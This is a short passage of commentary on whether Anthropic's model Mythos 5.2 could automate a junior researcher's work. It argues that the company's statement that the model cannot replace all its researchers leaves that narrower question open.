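Anthropic would have to say whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate entry-level research work, the question it asked about Opus 4.6 in February. It has said that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing all of its researchers, but that leaves the question open, because a model could do a junior researcher's job long before it could replace all the researchers.
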